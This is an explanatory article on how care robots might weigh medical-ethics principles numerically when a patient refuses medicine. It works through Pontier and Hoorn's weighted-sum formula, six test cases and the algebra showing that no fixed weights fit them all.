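# Beneficence and non-maleficence as numerical weights in care robots

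## What are care robots and the principles of medical ethics?

A care robot helps look after people who are old, ill or disabled, for example by giving reminders, fetching things, lifting people or calling a nurse. Since the mid-2000s, a few groups of researchers have tried to make these robots act ethically. They turn the principles that guide doctors and nurses into numbers, which the robot adds up and compares before it acts. In one of their standard test cases, a robot in a nursing home tells a resident that it is time for her medicine, and she refuses. The robot can accept the refusal, remind her again, or tell a nurse.

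Which of these is right depends on facts that can't be learned from her "no" alone. The pill may be a vitamin, or it may be what keeps her heart in rhythm. She may have been sick after the last dose and thought it over, or she may believe that she took the pill an hour ago. A nurse who knew her would probably ask, but a robot can do only what its designers provided for.

### What care robots do in practice

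This situation already arises with medicine robots in routine home care. Staff in the Finnish region of Päijät-Häme install these machines, which are essentially secure dispensers that can also give reminders. Melkas, Judl and colleagues (2025), in *Sustainability of Digital Home Care and Health Care Services*, report that 257 people there had one in 2022, or 15.3% of the region's home-care clients. A care worker fills the device every week or two, and it offers each dose on time. If the client leaves a dose, the device raises an alarm, whatever her reason. In effect, the service chose "tell a nurse" in advance for every client and every pill.

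A more recognisable robot, a wheeled Stretch 4 run by a University of New Hampshire laboratory, works in a flat in Durham, New Hampshire. Brian Marquis, who is 59, has dementia and a brain injury from a car crash; his wife Brenda, who looks after him, uses a motorised wheelchair. Several times a day the robot, which the couple call Robbie, prompts him through his routine of lunch, water, exercise and medicine. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) reports that the robot asks him whether he wants to exercise now and requests a yes or a no. According to 林 (2026), in *機器人陪長輩，家人少做什麼？*, a Chinese-language account of the same household, the robot follows a written routine that hangs on the wall. Robbie can help read the small print on a medicine bottle, but it does not decide whether Brian takes a drug, how much he takes or when that changes. 林 says that before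 the robot starts work, a family has to settle what to do when the old person refuses.

Robots can now work for long periods without supervision. The robot in *An in-situ participatory approach for assistive robots* patrolled a healthcare centre unsupervised for 327.8 hours over two months and inspected 7,656 rooms. In *Co-STAR* (2026), a robot spent a week in each of nine homes, leading people with dementia through 31 unsupervised sessions of mental exercises. These tasks are different from deciding how to respond to a refusal, and the Finnish and American examples both leave judgements about medicine to people. All-purpose household carers are also still a long way off. ABC News describes humanoid robots as far from useful in most homes, and as dangerous to frail people if the robots fall over.

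In *Assist-As-Needed*, Gangaraju, Inaparthy and colleagues (2025) describe a research prototype that helps people with dementia take their pills. They programmed Pepper, a humanoid robot about 1.2 metres tall, to start with a spoken reminder, add gestures if that fails, and finally lead the person to the bottle and talk them through each step. A language model conducts the conversation, and the researchers wrote its prompt to cover a user who "expresses reluctance" and to keep users motivated to finish the task. So far only healthy adults and people involved in dementia care have tried the robot, in a laboratory. The researchers measured success by whether the person completed the task, so a deliberate refusal counts the same as a failure caused by confusion. The robot's design therefore already includes a trade-off between the patient's wishes and the patient's health, but it is hard to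 see because it is in the wording of the prompt and the choice of measure.

### The four principles and the refused pill

Most of the researchers who wanted to make that trade-off explicit used the same textbook, Tom Beauchamp and James Childress's *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*. First published in 1979, it organised medical ethics around four principles: respect for autonomy, non-maleficence, beneficence and justice.

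Autonomy is the patient's self-determination. *Beyond the Metal Flesh* (Boch, Ryan and colleagues, 2023), a study of the ethics of care robots, describes it as including the freedom to make decisions about one's own body. In the example, autonomy counts in favour of accepting the refusal. But respecting the patient's decision also includes making sure that she understands what she is deciding, so a second reminder that explains what the pill is for can serve her autonomy. A fifth reminder in ten minutes is pressure, and if she gives in to it, her agreement is less her own decision than her refusal was.

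Beneficence is the duty to do the patient good. If a medicine would help her, beneficence is a reason to remind her again and, if that fails, to fetch someone who may persuade her. Non-maleficence is the duty not to harm her, so the robot must not hand her the wrong bottle, frighten her or nag her into distress. Justice concerns the fair distribution of care. It matters little with one resident and one pill, but it matters more when a nurse may be called, because a nurse who is answering an alarm about a vitamin cannot also help the man next door who has fallen.

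Boch and colleagues concede that the four principles don't settle every situation, including some in which the patient's will is unclear. Medical ethicists set a demanding standard for a clear will. They consider a decision fully autonomous if the patient intends it, has adequate information, and is free enough of outside pressure and of inner constraints such as irrational fear. The resident meets this standard if she knows what the pill does, remembers how ill it made her and prefers to do without it. She may not meet it if she refuses because her daughter told her to, which is outside pressure, or because a friend died shortly after taking a tablet and she now believes that all tablets kill, which is an inner constraint. This freedom is a matter of degree, since everyone's decisions are influenced by something.

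According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Principle of Beneficence in Applied Ethics*, law and ethics have settled that withholding a treatment is never a moral violation when the patient has validly refused it, even if she will die without it. A care robot therefore may not force a pill on a resident whose refusal is valid. This does not settle whether the robot may ask her again or report her to a nurse against her wishes.

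Overriding someone's known choice for their own benefit is paternalism, and philosophers disagree about whether it is ever justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that hardly any of them would allow it unless the person risks a substantial and preventable harm or loss, the action will probably prevent it, the benefits outweigh the risks, and no less restrictive alternative would work. A skipped heart drug may meet the first condition, unlike a skipped vitamin, but the last condition suggests trying a second reminder before an alarm. The same article describes one way of justifying paternalism that weighs the benefit to the patient against their interest in autonomy, so that the case is stronger when the benefit is larger and the intrusion smaller. This weighing doesn't require numbers, but a programmer might take it as a reason to use them.

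### Duties that bind unless a stronger one overrides them

Beauchamp and Childress took the logic of their principles from the British philosopher W. D. Ross, whose book *The Right and the Good* appeared in 1930. Ross thought that morality consists of several basic duties that do not derive from a single master principle. His list includes beneficence, non-maleficence, keeping promises, making amends and showing gratitude, but not respect for autonomy. Each is a prima facie duty, meaning that it binds unless a stronger duty overrides it in a particular case. According to 1000-Word Philosophy's *W.D. Ross’s Ethics of “Prima Facie” Duties* (2023), these duties always have some moral weight, but none of them always has priority.

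*William David Ross* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2010) gives the example of someone who has promised to meet a friend for coffee and, on the way, comes across an accident where they can give first aid. The promise counts against stopping and the victims' need counts in favour. Stopping is right on balance, but the promise still matters, and a decent person would ring the friend to apologise. Similarly, in the case of the refused pill, even if the robot is right to call a nurse, the resident's wish to be left alone is still a reason against calling.

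Ross described the right act as the one with the greatest balance of prima facie rightness over prima facie wrongness. In one of his examples, keeping a promise to Edward would produce 100 units of good, and breaking it would produce 101 for James. Ross held that one extra unit is nowhere near enough to justify breaking the promise. He also thought that the duty not to harm is more pressing than the duty to do good, except when the good very substantially outweighs the harm. Yet he insisted that there are no general rules for estimating how stringent one duty is compared with another. According to McNaughton and Rawling (2011), in *Deontological ethics*, Ross denied that there is an algorithm for finding the most stringent duty, and a person can only think about the considerations in favour of each course of action.

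John Rawls, the American political philosopher, called a theory of this kind only "half a conception". Without a way to weigh the principles against one another, he argued, two people who weigh them differently have nothing left to discuss. Ross's answer, in effect, was that fitting the facts matters more than tidiness, and Beauchamp and Childress agreed. They give no fixed ranking because any ranking would give the wrong answer in some cases. Not harming usually matters more than helping, but a doctor may prick a patient with a needle to save her life. In the nursing home, always putting autonomy first would leave a confused woman without her heart drug. If beneficence always came first, the robot would call a nurse whenever a resident skipped a vitamin. Beauchamp and Childress instead ask people to specify what a principle requires in a given kind of case and to balance it against the others.

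### Where harm comes from leaving someone alone

Most moral philosophers distinguish beneficence from non-maleficence, though some writers merge them. Non-maleficence prohibits causing harm, so a robot can satisfy it by staying in its charging station, while beneficence requires the robot to act to help people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that rules of beneficence are usually more demanding, and that people may favor some people over others when following them, such as by helping their own parents before strangers, whereas everyone has a duty not to injure anyone.

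The principles are harder to apply when the robot accepts the refusal and the resident falls ill for lack of the medicine, because the robot failed to prevent harm but did nothing to her. Beauchamp and Childress place preventing harm under beneficence, so on their scheme accepting the refusal falls short on beneficence but does not violate non-maleficence. Several of the designers who turned the principles into numbers instead counted failing to prevent harm under non-maleficence. The philosopher Bernard Gert held that preventing harm is only an ideal, not a general obligation, except for people whose role requires it.

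The choice of label matters once somebody has to enter the missed dose in a table. If not harming is the more stringent duty, moving the missed dose from beneficence to non-maleficence makes it count for more, although nothing about the resident has changed. A careless designer might enter it under both and count it twice. Gert's exception matters here too, since nursing is such a role. The Finnish service introduced its dispensers to replace some visits by care staff. If a machine replaces a nurse's eight o'clock visit and stays silent, it seems more like a carer who failed to turn up than a bystander. It seems reasonable to hold the service to the stricter standard in that case, but the terms "beneficence" and "non-maleficence" do not determine whether to do so.

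### Why a designer would want numbers

Machine ethics studies whether and how machines can take moral considerations into account when they act. In *Machine Ethics in Care*, Misselhorn (2024) separates devices whose design merely reflects a moral value, such as safety, from systems that represent the options in a situation and choose among them by moral criteria. The Finnish dispenser is of the first kind. She argues for building the second kind because a care robot lets people stay in their own homes for longer only if it does not need constant supervision, and an unsupervised robot will run into situations such as the refused pill. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006) presented *MedEthEx*, an early attempt at a computer adviser on medical ethics, as a first step towards machines that would deal sensitively with people who need health care.

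Such systems use two kinds of number, scores and weights. A score measures how far one action satisfies or violates one principle in one situation. On a scale from −2 to +2, accepting the refusal might score +2 on autonomy. On beneficence it might score −2 if the pill is the heart drug and 0 if it is the vitamin. A weight sets how much a principle counts. A designer might give autonomy a weight of 3 and beneficence a weight of 2, and these stay the same whichever pill is on the tray. The robot multiplies each score by the weight of its principle, adds up the results for each action and picks the action with the highest total. The formula that Matthijs Pontier and Johan Hoorn published in 2012 works roughly this way. Whether missing a particular pill deserves a −2 is largely a medical question, but choosing the weights requires a moral judgment about how much a patient's self-determination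 should count against her health.

Numerical weights are attractive partly because a robot cannot leave a hard case open, as a philosopher can. If it does nothing when a resident refuses a dose, it has accepted the refusal. Pirni, Balistreri and colleagues (2021), in *Robot Care Ethics Between Autonomy and Vulnerability*, point out that the more principles a machine has to respect, the more likely they are to conflict, and that it then needs a way to determine which one is stronger. A strict order of priority or a simple rule like the Finnish alarm would provide this, but only weights let the answer change with the stakes, so that a small risk to health gives way to the resident's wishes and a large one does not. That is much closer to what Ross had in mind than a ranking would be.

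Fixed weights still differ from what Ross had in mind, because a fixed weight is a general rule about the comparative stringency of duties, and Ross said that there are no such rules. A defender of numerical weights can reply that the scores reflect the particulars of each case, while the weights fix only what should stay the same across cases. Pirni and colleagues doubt that this kind of fix can ever be complete, because designers cannot foresee every situation and each new criterion for settling conflicts is likely to produce further conflicts.

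The remaining reasons are practical. A robot that computes its choice from scores and weights will respond to a refusal in the same way whenever it receives the same inputs, and people can inspect how it decides. Misselhorn argues that the moral basis of a care system's decisions should be transparent, and she is wary of systems that only learn from examples because their workings are hard to follow. Relatives can read a prompt that tells a language model to be supportive and still not know how many times it will let their mother say no. If they see that autonomy has a weight of 3 and beneficence a weight of 2, they can work out what the robot will do with a given set of scores and ask who chose the weights.

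## How does a weighted sum turn the principles into a decision?

Pontier and Hoorn (2012), in *Toward machines that behave ethically better than humans do*, describe a small program that chooses between accepting a patient's refusal and trying again to change the patient's mind. They took its formula from Silicon Coppélia, a computer model of emotional decision-making they had helped build. An agent in that model rates an action by multiplying how far the action should further a goal by the goal's importance. Pontier and Hoorn treated autonomy, non-maleficence and beneficence as goals. They left out justice because it plays no part in the cases they wanted to reproduce.

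Each action's scores on the three principles run from −1 to 1. The program then calculates:

total = (1 × autonomy score) + (0.74 × non-maleficence score) + (0.52 × beneficence score)

The action with the highest total wins.

Pontier and Hoorn treat the total as an estimate of how much an action adds to everyone's well-being. Working out every consequence for every person would take too much computing, so they use the three duties as a shortcut. This makes the program's aim utilitarian, since utilitarians hold that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being overall. Ross would presumably have objected to deriving the duties from a single aim.

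### Where the order of the weights comes from

Pontier and Hoorn rank autonomy first, non-maleficence second and beneficence third. They base this order on what they call a consensus in medical ethics, that a carer should challenge a patient's refusal only if the decision is not fully autonomous and accepting it would mean either some harm or a large loss of benefit. They conclude that autonomy is the most important duty because the others apply only when it is impaired. Non-maleficence outranks beneficence because any harm is enough to justify a challenge, while a small loss of benefit is not.

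This supports an order for the weights, but not their exact values. The paper gives no reason for choosing 0.74 rather than 0.7 or 0.9, or for choosing 0.52.

The chosen numbers also depart from the consensus in some cases. Suppose a resident refuses a tablet because of a false belief, and the tablet would spare her some mild harm but do her no other good. Under the consensus, the carer should try again, because any harm is reason enough. If the mild harm scores 0.5, trying again totals −0.5 + (0.74 × 0.5) = −0.13 and accepting her refusal totals 0.13, so the program accepts it. On the same scale, the program would get this case right only if non-maleficence weighed more than autonomy, which reverses the order that the consensus was supposed to justify.

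*Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?* (2025) reports that all the groups interviewed wanted residents' autonomy to come before care. One relative thought that a robot should encourage a resident to go to therapy but that the human should decide. The groups were less consistent about safety. When they discussed residents going back to their rooms alone, one answer was that safety comes first, because staff might not find the resident afterwards. The interviews therefore give some support for ranking autonomy above beneficence, but rather less for ranking it above non-maleficence.

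### Two refusals of the same antibiotic

Pontier and Hoorn tested the program on six cases, which they credit to *Deciding for Others*, a 1989 book by the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock. In one, a patient has an infection that will probably kill him, and an antibiotic is almost certain to cure it. He refuses the antibiotic because he has an irrational fear of medicines. The ethicists recommend trying again, since he is likely to die and his decision is not fully autonomous.

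Trying again scores −0.5 on autonomy, because it goes against his wishes without forcing anything on him, and 1 on each of the other principles. Accepting scores −1 on both of those. On autonomy it scores only 0.5, because it follows a wish that fear has distorted. The totals are:

- Try again: (1 × −0.5) + (0.74 × 1) + (0.52 × 1) = 0.76
- Accept: (1 × 0.5) + (0.74 × −1) + (0.52 × −1) = −0.76

The program tries again, as the ethicists would.

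Another patient refuses the same antibiotic for the same infection, but because of long-standing religious beliefs. The ethicists would accept his refusal because his decision appears fully autonomous. The only score that changes is the autonomy score for accepting, which rises from 0.5 to 1. That raises the total for accepting to 1 − 0.74 − 0.52 = −0.26, still well below the 0.76 for trying again, so the weighted sum alone gives the wrong answer.

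Pontier and Hoorn fixed this with a bonus rule. If an action has the maximum score on autonomy, the program adds 2 to its total, so the total for accepting the religious refusal rises from −0.26 to 1.74 and is now the highest. They wanted the program never to question a fully autonomous decision, and within their scoring scheme the rule guarantees this. Trying again always scores −0.5 on autonomy, so it can never total more than 0.76, while accepting a fully autonomous refusal always totals at least 1.74. The program therefore accepts such a refusal no matter how much harm will follow.

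Changing a single score can also change the decision. If accepting scored 0.9 on autonomy instead of 1, it would total −0.36 and lose. Pontier and Hoorn wonder whether the religious patient is free of outside pressure, since a religious leader may have influenced him. If they had scored his refusal the same way as the frightened patient's, the program would have tried to change his mind.

Buchanan and Brock also separate patients who are competent to make a decision from those who are not, but in their account, as Stanford University's *Capacity and the competent patient* summarises it, the standard for competence rises with the stakes. Someone who refuses a life-saving treatment has to show better understanding and reasoning than someone who refuses a minor one, so a slightly confused resident might be competent to refuse her vitamin but not her heart drug. The formula doesn't link autonomy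 to danger in this way. A designer who wanted that link would have to include the danger in the autonomy score, and the program would then count it again under the other two principles.

### All six cases

The table gives the scores in the order autonomy, non-maleficence, beneficence. The totals are recalculated from the published weights and scores.

| Refusal | Scores: try again | Scores: accept | Total: try again | Total: accept | Verdict |
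|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Life-saving antibiotic, from irrational fear | −0.5, 1, 1 | 0.5, −1, −1 | 0.76 | −0.76 | Try again |
| Life-saving antibiotic, on religious grounds | −0.5, 1, 1 | 1, −1, −1 | 0.76 | −0.26 + 2 = 1.74 | Accept |
| Antibiotic against complications that are unlikely to be severe, on religious grounds | −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1, −0.5, −0.5 | 0.13 | 0.37 + 2 = 2.37 | Accept |
| Medicine that only eases the symptoms of a virus, because of untrue rumours | −0.5, 0, 0.5 | 0.5, 0, −0.5 | −0.24 | 0.24 | Accept |
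| Chemotherapy that would add a few months, because the patient denies having cancer | −0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, −0.5, −0.5 | 0.13 | −0.13 | Try again |
| Simple surgery to remove a large facial growth, apparently from depression | −0.5, 0, 1 | 0.5, 0, −1 | 0.02 | −0.02 | Try again |

In four of the cases, Pontier and Hoorn print slightly different totals. They give −0.8 instead of −0.76 for accepting the frightened patient's refusal. They give 1.70 instead of 1.74 for accepting the religious refusal of the life-saving drug, apparently because they rounded −0.26 to −0.3 before adding the bonus. They print −0.26 and 0.26 for the virus, and 0.04 and −0.04 for the surgery.

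None of these differences changes a verdict, but rounding doesn't explain the last two. The printed virus totals would require a beneficence weight of 0.48, and the surgery totals a weight of 0.54. The surgery case is very close, and any beneficence weight below 0.5 reverses its verdict, so the program would get it wrong with a weight of 0.48.

The nursing home resident could fit several rows of the table, depending on the pill and her reason for refusing it. If she refuses a vitamin because she wrongly believes she has already taken it, she is like the patient who heard rumours about the virus medicine, and the robot accepts. If she makes the same mistake about her heart drug, she is more like the patient with the irrational fear, and the robot tries again. If she understands the risk and refuses the heart drug because of how ill it made her, the bonus rule applies and the robot accepts.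 To add the option of telling a nurse, someone would have to supply a third set of scores and decide whether fetching a nurse intrudes on her autonomy more than a second reminder does.

In the antibiotic cases, Pontier and Hoorn count failing to prevent harm under non-maleficence as well as beneficence. The untreated infection therefore lowers the score for accepting a refusal on both principles, by a total of 1.26, which is more than full autonomy can add. If they had followed Beauchamp and Childress and counted the infection under beneficence alone, accepting the religious refusal would have won by 0.48 to 0.02 without any bonus. But the cancer patient would then have had the same scores as the patient with the virus, and the ethicists want the carer to try again with one and accept the other's refusal.

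### What it means to match the ethicists

Pontier and Hoorn report that the program reached the same conclusions as expert ethicists in all six cases. The cases were short written descriptions with two possible actions each. The researchers simulated them on a computer, without a robot or a patient, and entered every score by hand. The program therefore did only the last step, the arithmetic, and did not have to determine whether a man was frightened or devout, or how ill he would become.

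The six cases were not an independent test of the weights either, because most of them have the same origin as the order of the weights. Anderson, Anderson and Armen (2006), in *An Approach to Computing Ethics*, had already used four of them, in almost the same words, to train their medical adviser MedEthEx. They took the correct answers from the intuitions of Buchanan and Brock and of the ethicist on their own team. The 2006 scores, on a scale from −2 to 2, are exactly double the later ones. From these four cases MedEthEx learned a rule for when to challenge a refusal, and Pontier and Hoorn cite this rule as the consensus behind their order of weights.

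The cases also could not have shown that non-maleficence should outweigh beneficence. Swapping the two weights, so that beneficence gets 0.74 and non-maleficence 0.52, leaves all six verdicts unchanged. In four cases the two principles have identical scores, and in the other two non-maleficence scores zero.

Anderson and colleagues warned that simple weights could not express how the duties relate to one another. Pontier and Hoorn concede that they needed an extra rule, but note that only one of their six cases required it. Other weights would not have helped, because no fixed set fits both the religious refusal of the life-saving antibiotic and the refusal of chemotherapy. Pontier and Hoorn also suggest that the program would have been recognisably human without the rule, since most lay people might well question a refusal that will lead to death.

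They acknowledge that a fully autonomous request for euthanasia would get the same scores as the religious refusal. In both cases the patient chooses freely and dies as a result, and the three scores don't distinguish between letting a patient die and killing him. The program would therefore accept the request, although active euthanasia is illegal in many countries.

### Mixing morality with other motives

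Pontier and Hoorn wanted the moral total to settle any moral conflict in a system that supports medical decisions. For a companion robot, they suggested giving "a bit less weight to moral reasoning", perhaps by treating moral goals like the robot's other goals. One of their reasons was that people often enjoy naughty characters in entertainment and may find morally perfect ones boring.

By 2014 they and three colleagues had a formula for such a mixture. Pontier, Widdershoven and colleagues, in *Moral Coppélia*, calculate an expected satisfaction for each action:

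expected satisfaction = (weight × morality) + (weight × expected utility) + (weight × expected emotional state)

The morality term is the weighted sum of the principles, which now include justice. The program calculates the autonomy score in that sum from two parts. The expected utility term is how far the action furthers the agent's own goals. The emotional term is higher when the action is expected to bring the agent's simulated emotions closer to their target levels. Each of these three terms has its own weight, in addition to the weights inside the moral sum.

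The researchers added emotions to reproduce how people judge. Most people would divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five, but they would not push a stranger off a footbridge to stop it. A program that uses only the principles treats these cases alike. The researchers also tied the weight of morality to a personality trait called Honesty-Humility, which covers sincerity, modesty and a lack of interest in wealth and status.

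To test the model, researchers asked 153 people how likely they would be to make a criminal choice in four scenarios. They tuned the model on half of the answers and used it to predict the other half. The full model predicted better than versions with only the moral, rational or emotional part. This is evidence about how people behave when tempted to commit a crime, but it gives no reason to build the same mixture into a care robot.

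In a care robot, the extra weights could undo the protection that the bonus rule was meant to provide. Suppose a companion robot's only goal of its own is to get doses taken. Trying again fully serves this goal and scores 1, while accepting scores 0. The designer gives morality and this goal a weight of 0.5 each and leaves emotions out. For the religious patient, accepting totals 0.5 × 1.74 = 0.87, and trying again totals (0.5 × 0.76) + (0.5 × 1) = 0.88. The robot therefore tries again, even though the moral sum alone favours accepting by 1.74 to 0.76.

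### A later system without weights on the principles

Researchers are still working on the case of the refused pill, but some no longer give the principles weights. Baldi, D'Asaro and colleagues (2025), in *Weighted Assumption Based Argumentation to reason about ethical principles and actions*, put numbers only on the facts of a case. In their example, a seriously ill patient with reduced mental capacity refuses a medicine that would very likely help her. They set the risk of physical harm at 0.7 and her reluctance at 0.9.

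Their program builds one argument for giving the medicine, from beneficence and the risk, and one against, from autonomy and the refusal. Each argument is only as strong as its weakest factual premise, so the argument against is stronger, at 0.9 to 0.7. The program presents both options with a slight recommendation against giving the medicine, and a human operator can overrule it.

Comparing a risk of 0.7 directly with a reluctance of 0.9 still weights the principles, in effect giving beneficence and autonomy equal weight. The 0.9 reflects how firmly the patient refuses, not how well she understands what she is refusing. Her reduced mental capacity raises the estimated risk but does not make her refusal count for less. Pontier and Hoorn's program would probably treat her like the patient with the irrational fear and try again.

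## Can any fixed set of weights match the ethicists' verdicts?

No fixed weights for autonomy, non-maleficence and beneficence reproduce all six verdicts if the program only adds up the weighted scores. With the bonus rule, a wide range of weights reproduces them, so the six cases don't determine the weights. Both results follow from algebra. The calculations in this section are this reference's own, based on the published scores and verdicts.

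### Six verdicts as six inequalities

Let a, n and b be the weights of autonomy, non-maleficence and beneficence. In the chemotherapy case, trying again totals −0.5a + 0.5n + 0.5b, and accepting totals 0.5a − 0.5n − 0.5b. The ethicists want the carer to try again, so the first total must be larger. This requires n + b > a, so the two health principles together must outweigh autonomy.

The same steps turn each of the other verdicts into a condition on the weights. The conditions here leave out the bonus.

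| Refusal | Verdict | Condition on the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Life-saving antibiotic, from irrational fear | Try again | n + b > 0.5a |
| Life-saving antibiotic, on religious grounds | Accept | n + b < 0.75a |
| Antibiotic against milder complications, on religious grounds | Accept | n + b < 1.5a |
| Medicine for the symptoms of a virus, because of rumours | Accept | b < a |
| Chemotherapy, because the patient denies having cancer | Try again | n + b > a |
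| Surgery on a facial growth, apparently from depression | Try again | b > 0.5a |

The second and fifth conditions contradict each other if the weights are positive. The religious refusal case requires n + b to be below 0.75a, while the case of the cancer patient in denial requires it to be above a. Negative weights, which would reward the robot for violating a principle, also fail, because the conditions from the virus and facial growth cases then contradict each other.

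The contradiction comes from the gaps between the two actions' scores. For the cancer patient, trying again scores 1 point higher than accepting on each health principle and 1 point lower on autonomy. For the religious patient, it scores 2 points higher on each health principle but only 1.5 points lower on autonomy. Any weighted sum that favours trying again with the cancer patient must therefore favour it even more strongly with the religious patient. The ethicists instead favour accepting the religious patient's decision, because it is fully his own.

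In 2006, Anderson and colleagues warned that simple weights are not enough, citing an earlier paper of their own. Pontier and Hoorn later accepted this. Two of the four cases that trained MedEthEx, the religious refusal and the refusal of chemotherapy, are enough to prove it. The 2006 scores are twice as large, but doubling the scores leaves the inequalities unchanged.

The 2014 article on Moral Coppélia gives the weighted sum without the bonus rule, but Pontier and colleagues still cite the earlier match with the ethicists in all six cases as one of the system's results. With the 2012 scores, that formula would fail to match the ethicists' verdict in at least one of the six cases, whatever the weights.

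### The result depends on the scores

The proof depends on Pontier and Hoorn's scores, and one of them is easy to question. The cancer patient would lose a few months of relatively pain-free life, which they score as half the loss of the man who would die of a curable infection. If they had scored the two losses equally, the condition for the cancer patient would have been n + b > 0.5a, and weights of 1, 0.1 and 0.6 would have matched all six verdicts without any bonus.

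The contradiction disappears if the cancer patient's loss counts for more than two thirds of the other man's. The figure used was half, which seems a reasonable estimate because the infected man could otherwise expect to recover. But nobody measured it; it came from a five-point scale on which "some harm" and "severe harm" are neighbouring steps. The result therefore shows only that no set of weights works with this particular scale. To show that no weighted sum could match the ethicists' verdicts, a critic would also need to show that no other reasonable scoring works.

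### What repairs the sum

With the published weights, accepting the religious refusal scores −0.26 and trying again scores 0.76. Any bonus above 1.02 would make accepting the refusal score higher, so the bonus of 2 is almost twice as large as necessary for these cases. A designer could get the same result without a bonus by giving a fully autonomous refusal an autonomy score above 2.02, instead of the 1 that Pontier and Hoorn gave it.

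The second repair shows that the plain sum fails because it treats the steps of the scale as equal, so its failure does not show that numbers are useless. On the published scale, a refusal scores 0.5 if it is not fully autonomous and 1 if it is, so full autonomy adds one step of 0.5. To match the ethicists' verdicts, it would have to add more than 1.52, or just over three steps.

The last step should be larger because competence is both a matter of degree and the basis for a yes-or-no decision. *Deciding for Others* and the literature that followed it use the concept in both ways. *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?* describes this double use. People understand their options and weigh the consequences to a greater or lesser degree, while doctors and lawyers mostly want to know whether someone is competent. A resident whose understanding improves from poor to fair has somewhat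 more of the ability, but if it improves enough to cross the threshold, she also gains the right to have her refusal stand, which an evenly spaced scale doesn't account for.

The repaired program is still a weighted sum, but it has a fourth feature, "fully autonomous", which is either 0 or 1 and has a weight of 2. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) uses a more general form of the same technique. Its quadratic model of people's choices is a weighted sum that also includes the square of each feature, which lets a feature count for more or less as it grows. Objections to the three-term formula therefore don't necessarily apply to weighted sums in general.

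A fixed bonus protects every fully autonomous refusal only because no score can exceed 1 and the weights of the other principles add up to less than 1.75. The published weights for non-maleficence and beneficence add up to 1.26. Suppose a designer adds justice with a weight of 0.5, and the religious patient's untreated infection would take nurses away from other patients, so that justice counts fully in favour of trying again. Trying again then totals 1.26 and accepting totals 1.24, including the bonus, so the refusal is no longer protected even though the designer hasn't changed the bonus rule.

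### Letting autonomy change what the other principles count for

Another fix would remove the reasons for trying again instead of outweighing them. Alcaraz, Knoks and Streit (2024), in *Estimating Weights of Reasons Using Metaheuristics*, represent a moral decision as a set of weighted reasons for and against each option, together with facts that change those weights. An amplifier increases a reason's weight, an attenuator decreases it, and an undercutter reduces it to zero. In their example, a person's promise to their mother to eat a piece of cake stops counting as a reason once she releases them from it.

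A programmer could make full autonomy an undercutter of the health reasons for trying again. For the religious patient, trying again would then total −0.5 and accepting would total 1. No amount of harm could change this, so there would be no bonus to calibrate. This is closer to Pontier and Hoorn's statement that the other duties apply only when autonomy is impaired, but further from Ross, who would say that the danger to the man's life remains a reason even when the carer rightly accepts his decision. A robot that has set this reason to zero has no reason left to keep checking on him.

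To test how much this structure matters, Alcaraz and colleagues generated artificial cases with five options each and tried to predict which options were permissible. When they gave every reason and modifier the same weight, they still got between 62% and 73% of the cases right, depending on how the modifiers worked. They conclude that good estimates of the weights contribute only about 30 to 40 percentage points of accuracy. The cases were random graphs, so the percentages are weak evidence about nursing. But they do suggest that choosing an exact weight, such as 0.74, matters less than identifying which facts switch a reason off.

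In their later system, Pontier and colleagues use a method between a sum and an undercutter to calculate a patient's autonomy. They multiply negative autonomy, which is freedom from interference, by positive autonomy, which is the ability to make a considered choice. Positive autonomy is itself the product of information, cognitive functioning and reflection. If negative autonomy or any of these three factors is zero, so is the patient's autonomy.

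This means that a second attempt takes less autonomy from a patient who isn't thinking clearly, because he has less to begin with. Suppose that trying again halves the patient's freedom from interference. The religious patient has a positive autonomy of 1, so his autonomy falls from 1 to 0.5. If the cancer patient has full information, cognitive functioning of 0.7 and reflection of 0.5, his positive autonomy is 0.35, so his autonomy falls from 0.35 to 0.175, a loss of only 0.175.

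Weights of 1, 0.15 and 0.3 reproduce all six verdicts without a bonus if the other three patients with impaired judgement also get 0.35 and the health scores run from 0 to 1, as other variables in that system do. The 0.35 is an invented figure. Pontier and colleagues tested this version of autonomy on Dutch court cases and report that it agreed with the judges, but they did not test it on the six refusals.

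### Uneven steps in other moral judgements

Equal steps also fit badly outside the refusals. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), an interview study about which patient should get a donated kidney, found that people use thresholds to dismiss some features as insignificant. They may ignore a difference until it is large enough to matter, whereas a weighted sum counts every difference, however small. The study warns that linear models are popular in moral settings partly because they are easy to interpret, which doesn't show that they match how people decide.

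*Algorithmic Impact* compares a plain weighted sum with a quadratic version. In one dataset, the plain sum predicted 89.9% of people's answers and the quadratic version 92.5%. No model of an individual could have predicted more than 93.1%, because people sometimes changed their answers when they met the same question twice. On data from the Moral Machine, an online experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare, the quadratic version did slightly worse than the plain sum, at 58.6% against 60.1%. Terms that let one feature change the effect of another did not help there either. The plain sum is therefore often a decent approximation, and a more flexible formula can make predictions worse when each person has answered only a few dozen questions.

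Language models also combine moral considerations unevenly, which matters for robots that use one for conversation, like the Pepper prototype. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) had ten leading models judge single acts, and then people described by two acts. Adding the ratings of the two acts explained 73% of the variation in how the models judged the people. Some of the remaining variation was systematic, since an extreme act consistently counted for more than its own rating predicted. A designer therefore could not safely predict such a model's choice by asking separately how bad a missed dose is and how bad nagging is, then adding the answers.

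These findings describe how people and models judge without showing that they judge correctly. An ethicist could reply that people who ignore small differences are being careless. Still, when a weighted sum departs from the ethicists' verdicts at the top of the autonomy scale, this is a known kind of failure.

### How tightly the cases fix the weights

With the bonus of 2 in place and the autonomy weight set at 1, the religious refusal requires only that n + b be below 1.75. The six verdicts then leave two conditions:

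- b lies between 0.5 and 1
- n + b lies between 1 and 1.75

The published weights of 0.74 and 0.52 satisfy both, but so do n = 0.2 and b = 0.9. On a graph of n against b, beneficence has the larger weight in five eighths of the permitted area and non-maleficence in the rest, so the cases do not determine which of the two health principles counts for more. The virus patient's case shows that autonomy outweighs beneficence, but the cases do not show whether it also outweighs non-maleficence, since n = 1.1 and b = 0.6 fit as well.

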